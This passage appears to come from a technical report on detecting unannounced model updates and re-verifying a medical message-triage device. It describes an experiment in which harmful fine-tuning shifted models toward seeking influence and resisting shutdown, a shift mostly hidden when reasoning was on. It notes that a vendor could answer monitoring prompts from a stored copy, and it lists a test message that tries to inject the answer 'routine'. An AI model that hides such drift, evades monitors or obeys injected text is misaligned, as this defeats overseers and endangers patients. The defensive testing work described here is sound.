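Jerry Kaplan of Stanford University tested several of these problems together in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, published in October 2026. Kaplan further trained two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, on 6,000 medical questions with answers, and varied the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all. The main comparison was with the same model trained only on correct answers, which separated the effect of harmful advice from that of extra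 training.

The experiment measured disposition, Kaplan's term for a model's stable tendencies. Thirty questions, each in six wordings, tested whether a model would seek more resources or influence than its task required. Another 30 tested whether it would accept being stopped or modified, and 35 more asked for harmful help. A separate language model scored the replies. Kaplan also tested the models on 240 medical questions that were not in their training data.

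Before looking for drift, Kaplan ran a null test, which compares a model with itself. Each version of each model answered every question twice, so the true difference was zero. The two self-interest scores still typically differed by about three percentage points. The 95% interval excluded zero in only two of 40 comparisons, about what chance would produce. A manufacturer that skipped the null test could easily mistake a three-point difference for the effect of an update.

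Most of the noise came from the models, not the scorer, so adding questions improved precision more than a better scorer would have. Rewording old questions helped less than writing new ones, because answers to different wordings of the same question were similar. This similarity made the variance of a comparison up to three times as large, so at worst 180 questions gave only as much information as 60 independent ones. A manufacturer that made 200 test messages by rewording a few dozen would have the same problem.

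An overall score can miss a large change in one disposition. In a preliminary run, Kaplan tested seven dispositions with 47 questions in six wordings each. Training Qwen entirely on harmful advice lowered its overall score by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, but lowered its score on self-interest by about 18 points. That second estimate was rough because there were so few questions, and a later test with new questions found a fall of 12 points.

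The most surprising result concerned reasoning, which Qwen can do before it answers. The table gives Qwen's results with reasoning switched on and off.

| Share of harmful training answers | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful medical answers, reasoning on | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 4% | 7% |
| Harmful medical answers, reasoning off | 0% | 8% | 25% | 42% | 51% | 54% |
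| Fall in self-interest score, reasoning on (points) | 0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 8.7 | 12.1 |
| Fall in self-interest score, reasoning off (points) | 0 | 4.7 | 15.0 | 30.4 | 36.1 | 42.9 |

Qwen looked almost unaffected by training in which three-quarters of the answers were harmful, as long as it could reason before answering. With the same weights but reasoning turned off, it gave harmful answers to 42% of the medical questions. The real rates were probably higher, because the scorer recognised only 77% of answers known to be harmful. Llama, which has no reasoning phase, behaved like Qwen with reasoning off.

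Readings of Qwen's internal state also moved steadily as the harmful share rose, although its answers after reasoning did not. A customer of a hosted model can't take such readings because they don't have access to the model's internals. They can test with reasoning both on and off if the vendor allows it.

A test with reasoning on is still useful if the device also runs with reasoning on, because the suite then measures the answers the device actually gives to patients' messages. The risk is that the setting changes later, as when Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code. A small reduction might do little harm, since about 256 tokens of reasoning were enough to hide most of the self-interest drift at the 75% level, but switching reasoning off could expose all of it. The manufacturer should fix the setting in its requests and repeat the suite whenever the setting changes.

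Kaplan caused this drift on purpose and did not test any vendor's updates. No vendor is likely to train a model mostly on harmful medical advice, and the two models were far smaller than the leading hosted ones. The effect sizes are therefore weak evidence of what a silent update would do. The experiment does show that a model's weights can change a great deal while a reasonable-looking test detects almost no change.

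### Whether the fault lies in the standard

A defender of IEC 62304 could reply that it leaves test design to the manufacturer and never demands exact matching or a single run. A suite that runs each of 600 messages five times, with a strict limit on missed emergencies and a looser one on false alarms, fits the standard as well as 200 exact comparisons do. Zhou adapts regression testing for regulated software to language models by matching tests to particular risks.

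This reply seems right about exact matching and single runs. Both are habits from ordinary programming, and a manufacturer can drop them without waiting for a new edition of the standard.

A better regression suite helps less with choosing which tests to repeat, because the vendor still has not described what the silent update changed. The manufacturer therefore still has to repeat every test that involves the model.

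The standard's requirement that someone else be able to repeat a test also becomes ambiguous, because another tester could follow the same procedure on an unchanged model and get different pass/fail results. The sensible reading is that the error rates should agree within a stated margin, but an assessor could reasonably expect the individual results to agree.

The standard also does not set a minimum number of cases or runs. A manufacturer that runs 200 messages once and another that runs 600 messages five times can both produce complete records for the same clauses. The first would have a 37% chance of missing an error that affects five patients a day, and an assessor who checked only that the records were complete would not notice the difference.

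## Detecting a model change that nobody announced

When a vendor updates the model without notice, the manufacturer can use monitoring to trigger change control. It sends the model the same prompts on a schedule and compares the answers with a stored baseline. Available methods compare the accuracy of the answers, their wording, or the probabilities the model assigns to them. The methods that are cheapest to run and most sensitive to change give the least information about whether patients are worse off.

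### A performance test every night

Innolitics' *FDA Strategy for Foundation Models, Gen AI, LLMs, AI Scribes, and Beyond* (2024) proposes the simplest form of monitoring, in a set of questions the consultancy sent to the FDA. Its device, Contrast Llama, reads the text stored with CT scans and labels the scans with details such as whether the patient received a contrast agent. Meta's open model Llama 3.2 90B does the labelling, and it runs on a cloud company's servers because it is too large for ordinary hardware.

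Innolitics planned to rerun the device's performance test every night to check whether the cloud company had changed the model. The main test set has 200 scan descriptions, half from a public archive and half written by another language model. Two radiology technicians and OpenAI's o1-preview label them independently, and a radiologist settles disagreements. o1-preview alone labels another 2,000 descriptions. The device passes if its sensitivity and specificity both exceed 90%.

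A nightly rerun needs no special access to the model, and it measures the task that the device performs. But a fixed pass mark is a poor way to detect change. Suppose the message-flagging app catches 98% of urgent messages and an update lowers that to 92%. The app would still usually pass, even though the number of missed patients would rise from one a day to four. Innolitics also planned to compare repeated runs with each other, but gave no limit on how far they could differ.

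The FDA has not adopted the proposal as policy. In August 2026 it asked for comments on a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which it describes as neither draft nor final guidance. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), one of the FDA paper's 26 questions concerns changes that a model's developer makes. The FDA paper's monitoring options include repeating the original benchmark tests, having independent clinicians review samples of real answers, and watching for drift. Innolitics sells regulatory services and has campaigned for the FDA to accept less evidence before approval in exchange for such monitoring, so it has an interest in what the FDA decides.

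### Comparing wording instead of accuracy

A manufacturer can look for a change without knowing the right answers, so doctors do not have to label test cases. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares two samples of text, one from a reference, such as the same API last month, and one from the API today. The test checks whether both samples could have come from the same model.

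In their main experiments, the researchers asked models to continue 25 passages from Wikipedia, usually ten times each, with answers of up to 50 tokens. They measured the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which both have the same token. The distance between samples A and B is then

distance = average similarity within A + average similarity within B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

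If the model is unchanged, answers from the two samples resemble each other as much as answers within each sample do, and the distance is close to zero. A permutation test shows whether a larger distance could be due to chance. The tester shuffles the answers between the two samples many times and recalculates the distance each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a distance at least as large as the original distance.

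With ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning it detected a typical distortion about three times in four. The distortions included coarser numerical precision and hidden watermarks. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues then checked 31 endpoints, each of which was one of four Meta Llama models as served by one company. Each check cost less than a dollar. Eleven endpoints differed from the weights Meta had released. These differences were not necessarily silent updates, since a company may have served its altered version from the first day.

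*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reached a less favorable conclusion. For smaller models with reduced numerical precision, the tests' power stayed below 20% and was usually near 5%, no better than the false alarm rate. The paper also found that different serving software could produce a large distance between copies of the same model, and concluded that such tests cannot be fully trusted. For a device manufacturer, though, an alarm about new serving software is useful, because pinning does not hold the serving stack constant. Comparing an API's current answers with its past ones also avoids alarms about differences that already existed.

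### Log-probability tracking, step by step

A log probability is the natural logarithm of the probability that a model gives to a token. Some APIs return it with the answer for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. In an earlier example, a silent update lowered the probability of "urgent" from 73% to 62%. A manufacturer that sees only the words would need many messages to notice this, but one that also sees log probabilities would find a drop from −0.31 to −0.47 in the first reply.

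Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, built a monitor on this idea that needs only a one-letter prompt:

1. Send the prompt "x", request one token of output, and store the log probabilities that come back.
2. Repeat this N times, because log probabilities fluctuate slightly between identical requests.
3. Average the N values for each token. If a reply does not list a token, use the lowest value in that reply, since the true value cannot be higher.
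4. Collect a second sample of N replies later and average it in the same way.
5. Calculate the average absolute distance between the two sets of averages.
6. Run a permutation test on the replies to obtain a p-value.

The formula for the distance in step 5 is

S = (1/n) × Σ |a(i) − b(i)|

where a(i) and b(i) are the average log probabilities of token i in the two samples, and n is the number of different tokens seen in either. Suppose three tokens average −0.70, −1.20 and −2.50 in the baseline and −0.74, −1.15 and −2.53 a month later. The differences are 0.04, 0.05 and 0.03, so S is 0.04. If only 2 of 1,000 shuffles give a value that large, the p-value is 0.002 and the model has very probably changed. If the replies normally fluctuate by that much, many shuffles will reach 0.04 and the test will find nothing.

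A meaningless letter works as a prompt because retraining a model or rounding its weights usually changes all of the weights, which slightly shifts even unrelated answers.

Chauvin and colleagues measured their method's accuracy on five small open models. They made 58 altered versions of each model by training it further, adding random noise or removing weights. They compared their method with model equality testing and with 100 algebra questions from MMLU, a standard knowledge benchmark. The table gives each method's AUC, the probability that it scores a changed model higher than an unchanged one. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect method.

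| Method | AUC | Smallest share of removed weights it reliably detected | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | About 0.1%, or less | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | About 6% | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | 50% | $146 |

The 95% intervals for log-probability tracking and the algebra questions overlap, so the difference in accuracy between them is uncertain, although they clearly differ in cost. The prices are based on sending each prompt once an hour at GPT-4.1's rates. At that pace, collecting a sample of ten replies takes ten hours, but sending all ten requests every hour would still cost less than two dollars a year.

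### How often endpoints changed

The low cost let Chauvin and colleagues query 189 endpoints from ten companies every hour for more than four months in 2025. They compared each day's 24 replies with the previous 24 and flagged a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. This gave 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints.

| Company | Endpoints | Combined years of observation | Suspected changes |
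|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Microsoft Azure | 4 | 1.6 | 2 |
| xAI | 14 | 2.8 | 1 |
| Fireworks | 14 | 4.1 | 9 |
| Six others | 138 | 27.4 | 25 |
| Total | 189 | 42.8 | 37 |

Endpoints changed 0.86 times a year on average. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and serve, accounted for 34 of the 37 changes, but they also made up most of the sample. If every endpoint at OpenAI, Azure and xAI served a closed model, endpoints serving closed models changed about 0.3 times a year on average, and those serving open-weight models about 1.1 times.

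The result for OpenAI is encouraging for a manufacturer that uses its models directly, but zero changes in 6.9 years of observation is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with one change every 2.3 years per endpoint. The rule for flagging changes was also strict, so the figures are best read as a count of large changes. The rule would not have flagged the update that lowers "urgent" from 73% to 62% and raises "routine" from 27% to 38%, because that gives an S of only about 0.25 across those two tokens.

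The companies confirmed none of the changes. Chauvin and colleagues wrote to some of the companies in June and July 2025 about the changes they suspected by then. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius would not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

### Prompts on which two answers tie

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that detects model changes using only the text of the model's answers. The researchers developed it because only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, returned log probabilities. The method uses border inputs, which are prompts where two or more tokens tie for the highest score.

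If one of two tokens scores d higher than the other, the model picks it with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−d / T)), where T is the temperature. The table shows the effect of an update that raises the leading token's score by 0.05.

| Prompt | Share of the leading token at T = 1 | Share of the leading token at T = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Tie (lead grows from 0 to 0.05) | 50% → 51% | 50% → 99% |
| Clear lead (lead grows from 1 to 1.05) | 73% → 74% | 100% → 100% |

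At a low temperature, an ordinary prompt gives the same answer before and after the update. But a border input, for which the model was about equally likely to give either of two answers, gets nearly the same answer every time after the update. A few requests are enough to detect this change.

Chauvin and colleagues prove a general version of this. With two tokens, if p is the probability of one of them and the update changes the gap between their scores by δ, then the strength of the signal relative to the sampling noise is

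signal-to-noise ratio squared = p(1 − p) × δ² / T²

As T approaches zero, the ratio grows without limit for a tie because p(1 − p) stays at 1/4. The ratio falls to zero when there is a clear leader, because p(1 − p) then shrinks much faster than T².

Exact ties should almost never occur, but computers round the scores, and small fluctuations on the server can change which of two close scores is higher. The researchers tried 1,000 one-token prompts on each of 131 inexpensive endpoints and found at least one border input on 73% of the endpoints.

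To set up the monitor, the user sends each candidate prompt three times at temperature zero and keeps those that get more than one answer. The user then sends each remaining prompt 50 times to build a reference sample of the tokens that can appear. The monitor reports a model change if a token appears in only one of the reference and new samples.

This rule needs enough new answers. When two tokens are equally likely, three answers will be identical 25% of the time even if nothing has changed. With ten answers, that falls to 0.2%. The researchers kept costs down in their experiments by taking three answers to each of five prompts and averaging how much the tokens' shares had changed. On the altered models, this method reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year. Model equality testing, adapted to temperature zero, reached 0.88 for $67 a year.

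Chauvin and colleagues also checked 53 commercial endpoints once a day for 23 days. They counted a change as persistent if the average shift stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four more. Eight endpoints met that condition. One clearly matched an announcement by the hosting company Together AI on 29 January 2026 that requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters would go to a different model with 14 billion. Eight changes across the 53 endpoints in 23 days amount to about 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the log-probability study. The endpoints were mostly cheap ones and the period was short, so this rate probably does not apply to the leading vendors' own services.

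### Leading models that block the cheap methods

A manufacturer that uses one of the newest models may not be able to use either method. GPT-6 Astra does not return token probabilities or accept a custom temperature. Anthropic's recent Claude models accept only a temperature of 1.0, at which a border input is no more sensitive than other prompts. Hidden reasoning can also block the search for border inputs, which failed on two Amazon Bedrock endpoints because the API concealed the model's reasoning, including the first token.

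Support for log probabilities can also depend on settings. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer quotes an error message stating that reasoning models do not support them. Another customer reports in *GPT-5.1/5.2* that both models return them with reasoning off, unless the customer also enforces an output format. If the message-flagging app enforces the format of its verdicts, the monitor would have to run with different settings from the device to get log probabilities.

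*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, a more expensive method that works at any temperature. Every few hours, it sends 800 short requests from a fixed set of prompts, converts the answers into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning, and measures how far they have moved from the baseline. It also accumulates evidence across checks, so a small but lasting change eventually triggers an alarm.

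In trials on a model that the researchers ran themselves, the monitor took one check to detect a new model, a new version, different serving software or lower precision. It took 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6, which would be four and a half days at one check every six hours.

In December 2025, Stability Monitor flagged a change at a model endpoint run by the commercial hosting company Parasail. Parasail confirmed that it had switched to another hardware provider after a machine failed. Such confirmation is rare. For the same model at DeepInfra, nearly every check in November 2025 triggered an alarm. A manufacturer could not investigate that many alarms and would do better to choose another host.

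### What an alarm leaves open

An alarm shows that the model's answers have shifted, but not why or whether the shift matters to patients. Parasail's new hardware may have been harmless. One alarm in the log-probability study came from a change in how tokens appeared as text, while the probabilities stayed the same. High sensitivity makes alarms over harmless changes more common, because a method that detects the removal of 0.1% of a model's weights will also detect many changes that never alter a verdict.

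Chauvin and colleagues do not try to distinguish infrastructure changes from model changes. They treat their method as a cheap first check that leads to a fuller investigation. That seems the right way to use it for a medical device too. The manufacturer should not stop the device, or declare it safe, based only on replies to the letter "x".

Monitoring that detects no change is also weak evidence that nothing has changed for patients. The vendor may have changed a part of the service that the monitoring prompts do not test. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) notes that Anthropic brought back Claude Fable 5 on 1 July 2026 with the same weights but a new safety filter. A monitoring prompt such as the letter "x" would presumably pass both the old and new filters, but a patient's message about an overdose might not. A vendor could even recognise monitoring prompts and answer them from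 a stored copy, although it would risk its reputation.

Checking the model name returned with each answer is free and worthwhile, but it is not enough to detect an unannounced change. Facchini asked language models how much to invest in startups whose founders differed only in name and university. Over five weeks in September and October 2026, the name returned always matched the name requested, yet Claude Fable 5.1's preference for founders from elite universities rose from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations.

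Facchini also tested the snapshot gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 in September 2025 and again a year later, with identical prompts and 5,400 requests each time. Nine effects of the founders' backgrounds, taken together, had changed (p = 0.005), but none had clearly changed on its own under the stricter of two tests. Because Facchini had not stored the returned model name in 2025 and the tests were a year apart, nobody can say when a change happened or what caused it. Facchini found that vendors' documents give dates for retirements and redirected names, but usually not for changes in how vendors serve an unchanged model.

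A manufacturer should therefore record how large a change its monitor could have missed, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* recommends. If the app catches 98% of 500 urgent test messages at release and 98% of another 500 tonight, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 1.7 percentage points. The manufacturer can report that the app probably misses no more than one extra patient a day, which is more useful to an assessor than "no change detected".

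### From an alarm to a problem report

If the maintenance plan lists the monitor's prompts, schedule and limit, an alarm can enter IEC 62304's process as a problem report, just as a doctor's complaint would. For the clinic's quiet Tuesday, with a check every six hours, the report might contain the following:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Finding | Answers differ from the release baseline by more than the limit in two consecutive checks |
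| Configuration | Model name, platform, region, request settings and system prompt version |
| Last normal check | Monday, 20:00 |
| Alarms | Tuesday, 02:00 and 08:00 |
| Messages in doubt | All since Monday, 20:00 |
| Possible harm | Urgent messages without a flag |
| Cause | Unknown; manufacturer has asked the vendor |

The manufacturer then tests the device's clinical performance and decides whether to open a change request. The manufacturer may never learn the cause, given how vendors answered the researchers. An assessor might object to closing a report with an unknown cause, but the manufacturer can at least show that it asked the vendor and measured the effect.

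The limit has to keep false alarms rare enough that people take alarms seriously. If an unchanged model has a 5% chance of triggering an alarm each night, the manufacturer will investigate about 18 false alarms a year. At the rate in the log-probability study, it would see about one real change a year. Requiring alarms on two consecutive nights would cut false alarms to about one a year, if the nights are independent, but it would delay every real alarm by a day.

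The manufacturer also needs to keep the answers stored at release as its baseline and compare every check with them. Stability Monitor adopts the newest answers as its baseline after each alarm, and the log-probability study compared each day only with the day before. Both methods suit researchers who are counting changes. In a medical device, resetting the baseline would make the changed model the standard for later checks before anybody had assessed it, and comparing only consecutive days could miss a slow drift over several weeks.

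### Between two checks

If the monitor runs at 2 a.m. and the vendor changes the model at 3 a.m., the app will process nearly a full day's messages before the next check. An update that causes five additional misses a day would affect almost five patients before the first alarm. Hourly requests shorten this delay less if the monitor averages them over a day. Under the rule in the log-probability study, a change that eventually shifts S by 2.0 would take about 12 hours to reach the limit of 1.0.

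Checking only at night can also miss faults that appear only at busy times, because server load affects a model's answers. Such a fault could harm patients every morning without appearing in any test.

Intermittent faults are the hardest to detect. When Anthropic's routing fault began in August 2025, it affected about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A monitor that sent one request an hour would have had only an 18% chance of reaching a faulty server in a day, and a single odd reply would hardly have changed the average. Spreading the checks over the day and sending them from the same account and region as the device would improve the odds with little extra effort. Even so, a fault that affects fewer than 1% of requests will probably reach patients before the monitor detects it.

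## Re-verifying a device after its model has changed

After a silent update, a manufacturer can choose its tests by risk, since it cannot limit re-testing to the affected units. It decides in advance which failures would hurt patients most, writes a fixed suite of tests for them, and runs the whole suite on the complete device whenever the model may have changed.

### A suite organised by risk

Zhou proposes such a suite for regulated software. The framework sorts the failures of a language model feature into six categories: factual errors and omissions, harmful or out-of-scope advice, privacy and security problems, bias, instability when something changes, and misuse. Each category has its own type of test, and the most valuable cases go into a frozen regression suite. The team reruns that suite after a change to the model version, the prompt or the documents the model draws on. These triggers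 work only if somebody knows about the change, so a manufacturer that uses a hosted model should also rerun the suite when the monitor raises an alarm.

The oracles check whether an answer meets a constraint, so harmless rewording does not cause a failure. For the message-flagging app, the suite could look like this:

| Risk | Test messages | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Missed emergency | Urgent messages, both clear-cut and borderline | The message appears in the same-day queue |
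| False alarm | Routine messages | The app flags no more than a set share |
| Out-of-scope advice | Patients who ask what dose to take | The model returns one of the two permitted verdicts and no advice |
| Bias | Pairs that differ only in the patient's age or sex, where neither matters medically | Both messages get the same verdict |
| Misuse | A chest-pain message that also tells the model to answer "routine" | The app still flags the message |

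Tests for leaks of private data matter less here, because a one-word verdict has no room for another patient's details.

The suite should run on the whole device, since an update could change the format of the model's replies in a way the unit that reads them can't handle. But the rest of the device can hide the model's mistakes. For example, the temperature rule flags a patient with a stroke and a fever of 39.5 °C even if the model answers "routine". The suite should therefore include urgent messages from patients without a fever, and the test record should contain the model's answer as well as the final flag.

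Zhou also suggests matching the amount of testing to the size of the change. A new model provider might call for the full suite plus red teaming, in which testers try to make the model fail, while a small prompt edit might need only part of the suite. The size of a silent update is unknown, so the manufacturer should treat it like a new provider. Running only part of the suite after a small prompt edit seems too lenient for a class C product, given that a single added line made Claude Code measurably worse.

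The framework is a proposal with little evidence to support it. Zhou presents a case study of a help assistant in a clinical research platform, but gives only examples of how the assistant could fail and no test results. Zhou acknowledges that nobody has evaluated the framework across several organisations and that it sets no thresholds. The manufacturer still has to work out how many test cases to run and which results to accept.

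### How many cases a comparison needs

Suppose the old version of the model gets 95% of cases right, and the manufacturer wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 92%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. If each version answers its own random sample of cases, the usual formula for the size of each sample is

n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.8416 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

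where p₁ is 0.95, p₂ is 0.92 and p is their average, 0.935. The constants 1.96 and 0.8416 come from the 5% level and the 80% power. The result is 1,059 cases per version.

The manufacturer needs fewer cases if both versions answer the same ones, because a hard message tends to be hard for both and its difficulty cancels out. Only cases where one version is right and the other is wrong then count. Suppose 5% of cases flip from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right, which is again a net fall of 3 points. With d as the total share of flips, 0.07, the formula for McNemar's test is

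n = [1.96 × √d + 0.8416 × √(d − 0.03²)]² / 0.03²

and the result is 609 cases.

The advantage shrinks as flips become more common. If 7% of cases flip from right to wrong and 4% from wrong to right, the net fall is still 3 points, but the manufacturer needs 957 cases. Some flips come from sampling alone, so it helps to run each case several times and compare the averages.

Pairing requires the old model's answers, so after a silent update it works only if the manufacturer has a record of them. The manufacturer may have stored them at release, or it may be able to use the product's log, which contains the old model's verdicts on messages that patients sent. If privacy rules let it keep those messages, it could send last month's to the new model and compare the verdicts.

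### Failing to find harm and ruling it out

Both sample sizes are for detecting a fall. To accept a changed model, the manufacturer has to show that any fall is tolerably small, which takes a different test. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, build an acceptance gate on this distinction. Before testing, the developer divides the cases into groups, or slices, and sets the largest fall it will tolerate in each. It accepts the new model only if, in every group,

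measured change − z × standard error ≥ −tolerance

where z is 1.645 for a 5% error rate. Otherwise it keeps the old model.

A team that accepts any model without a statistically significant fall is in effect using a plus sign in that formula. With a tolerance of 2 points and a standard error of 1 point, a measured fall of 3 points passes this loose rule, because −3 + 1.6 is −1.4. Even a measured fall of 1 point fails the strict rule, because −1 − 1.6 is −2.6. More test cases reduce the standard error, which makes the strict rule easier to pass and the loose rule harder. A manufacturer using the loose rule would therefore have the best chance of passing if it tested as little as possible.

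Zhang and colleagues simulated a model that fell just beyond the tolerance in one of 32 groups, with 512 cases per group. The loose rule released it in 99.7% of trials and the strict rule in 2.6%. The strict rule guarantees that a model worse than the tolerance in any group has at most a 5% chance of release. This guarantee covers only the groups that the developer defined, and only the average within each.

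The drawback is that this method needs a lot of data. In a test with small neural networks that read handwritten digits, every run ended with the old network, even in a second experiment where the update had raised average accuracy from 94.8% to 95.9%. The test used a very cautious formula that makes no assumption about how the scores vary. With only 35 to 37 test cases per digit, the formula allows for a chance error of about 41 points, so no realistic network could have passed with a tolerance of 3 points.

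For the message-flagging app, the same formula would require about 60,000 messages in each of four groups to give an equally good model an 80% chance of passing with a tolerance of 2 points. The ordinary approximation is far less demanding:

n = (1.645 + 0.8416)² × d / tolerance²

If both versions catch 98% of urgent messages and make their errors independently, d is 0.039 and the manufacturer needs 606 urgent messages for a tolerance of 2 points. That tolerance allows one extra missed patient a day at this clinic. Halving it to 1 point raises the number of messages to 2,424. No formula can supply the tolerance, so the manufacturer has to justify its choice in the risk analysis.

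The gate can work from the old model's answers without its weights, but its fallback needs the old model itself, which a silent update has removed. So a manufacturer that uses a hosted model has to prepare another fallback, such as a second snapshot it has already verified or staff who read every message.

### Labels only where two versions disagree

Doctors have to decide which test messages are urgent, and their time is expensive. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) reduces that work by using the fact that if two versions of the model give the same verdict on a message, that message cannot make one version more accurate than the other, whatever the right answer is. The error rate therefore cannot change by more than the share of messages on which the versions disagree.

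Both versions of the model process the same messages. If the upper confidence limit on their disagreement rate is below the tolerance, the operator accepts the update without labeling messages. Otherwise, experts label a sample of the disagreements until the confidence interval for the change in the error rate supports a verdict. The method has a 95% probability of never giving a false verdict, no matter how often the operator looks at the results.

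Balachandran tested the method on 785 pairs of old and new models. Most were simple classifiers of text, documents or images, and 70 were language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters that Balachandran had trained further. In the main test, the method caught 651 of 660 runs with a fall of at least 2 points and raised no false alarms in 2,406 runs with harmless updates. It passed 56% of the certifiable harmless updates without needing any labels. Those with more disagreement needed a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 when experts labelled randomly chosen messages.

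The method suits one-word verdicts, but Balachandran excludes open-ended text whose quality somebody has to judge. It requires answers from both versions of the model, but not their weights. Balachandran lists a vendor's silent swap among the updates that need such an audit. After a swap, however, the old version can no longer answer new messages, so the manufacturer would have to use the old answers in its log. If the new model's answers differ from the logged ones on 2% of last month's 30,000 messages, doctors have to read 600.

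Accepting the update without labels would be dangerous for this app. Suppose the tolerance is 1% and the versions disagree on 8 of every 1,000 messages. With enough traffic the update passes, yet all eight could be urgent messages that the new model misses, when the app receives about 50 urgent messages a day. The theory allows errors to be weighted differently. If a missed emergency counts ten times as much as a false alarm, the versions must disagree on fewer than 0.1% of messages to meet the same tolerance. A hosted model may give different answers to the same message more often than that, so doctors would usually have to label the disagreements.

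### Changes confined to a declared area

*Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, 2026) comes closest to the standard's idea of affected units. Before training, the developer declares the kind of input on which the model's behaviour may change, and publishes a checksum of the declaration so that nobody can alter it later. The developer then compares the old and new models' decisions on all other inputs. The aim is to certify that no more than a chosen share of those decisions changed, with at most a 5% chance of issuing the certificate wrongly. The comparison needs no labels because it measures change, not correctness.

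The results suggest that training a model in one domain usually changes its answers in others. The researchers used about 34,000 questions, mostly multiple-choice, from eleven domains. Training Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 medical exam questions changed 9.9% of its answers outside medicine. Accuracy on those outside questions rose by 1.1 points, so an accuracy check alone would not have revealed a problem. When they trained the same model to label science news as business, 90% of the changed answers were to questions unrelated to news, and accuracy outside news fell by 10.5 points. Without extra measures, none of the updates made with LoRA, a common low-cost training method, met a 5% limit on changes outside the trained domain.

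The models could meet the limit once Usama and Qadir also trained them to repeat their old answers to other questions in the same format. Changes outside each update's scope then fell to 1.4% for the medical update and 1.1% for the news update. Each certificate required between 200 and 1,750 unlabelled questions. The extra training did not produce a certificate for open-ended chat, where regrouping the requests on the server alone changed the substance of 11% to 21% of an unchanged model's replies.

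The check needs only the two models' answers, but the remedy needs access to training. The manufacturer can't declare an area for a vendor's update or train the model to stay within it. The check may be more useful for the manufacturer's own prompt edits, which the researchers did not test. If the manufacturer adds an instruction about messages in Spanish, it can run both prompts on the same snapshot and count how many verdicts on English messages change. A 5% limit would be far too loose, since 5% of the clinic's messages is 50 a day, which is also the number of urgent messages. The average can also hide a small group of inputs on which the model's answers change completely, as the researchers found when they edited individual facts.

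### Choosing a replacement

If the changed model fails its gate, the manufacturer has to find a fix. It might try 30 versions of the system prompt and keep the one with the best score, but the best of 30 scores is partly due to luck. Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, calls an update a false improvement if it looks better on the data used to choose it but is no better on separate data.

BRIDGE divides the labelled cases into three parts. It picks the best candidate on two parts, tests that candidate on the third, and repeats the process until each part has been used for testing. It then resamples the combined results 20,000 times and accepts an update only if the gain exceeds 0.005 in about 95% of the resamples.

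Sunaryono tried this retrospectively on 12 clinical tasks from six sources, including mammography records, intensive care admissions and US health surveys. The main measure was net benefit:

net benefit = true positives / n − 0.25 × false positives / n

so that finding one sick patient was worth four false alarms. When the rule was to accept any gain, 20.0% of the accepted updates were false improvements. BRIDGE accepted 1,199 updates in 2,400 decisions, and none was a false improvement.

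The clinical evidence is weaker than it appears from those numbers. All the false improvements under the simple rule came from two survey programmes, and a comparison across the six sources gave a p-value of 0.17. Sunaryono ran this test after an earlier test on the same tasks, using a different main measure, failed its pass criterion. The accepted updates also raised the number of flagged patients from 98 to 386 per 1,000, with about 91 more true cases and 197 more false alarms. This is a clear gain in net benefit, but a clinic with few nurses might not consider it an improvement.

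BRIDGE's formal guarantee applies across many decisions rather than to a single device. For artificial tasks drawn from a single population, at most 3.56% of accepted updates were false improvements, with 95% confidence. BRIDGE keeps the current model when no candidate is clearly better, which would be the wrong default when the current model has just failed.

The table shows what each gate requires. Every gate needs answers from the old model. None of the tests involved a hosted model in a medical device.

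| Gate | Expert labels | Weights | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | For every test case | Not needed | Simulations and handwritten digits |
| Balachandran | For some disagreements, sometimes none | Not needed | Classifiers, including small language models |
| Usama and Qadir | None | Only to train the model to pass | Language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters |
| Sunaryono | For every test case | Not needed | Models that use tables of data |

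For the message-flagging app, Zhang and colleagues' strict rule seems the best basis for accepting or rejecting a changed model, because it lets the manufacturer set a separate tolerance for missed emergencies. Balachandran's method can reduce the amount of labelling needed when the log is available.

### Using the same suite again and again

IEC 62304 requires tests that someone else can repeat, which favours a fixed test suite. But Balachandran warns that repeated use exhausts fixed suites and that they cannot reflect current traffic.

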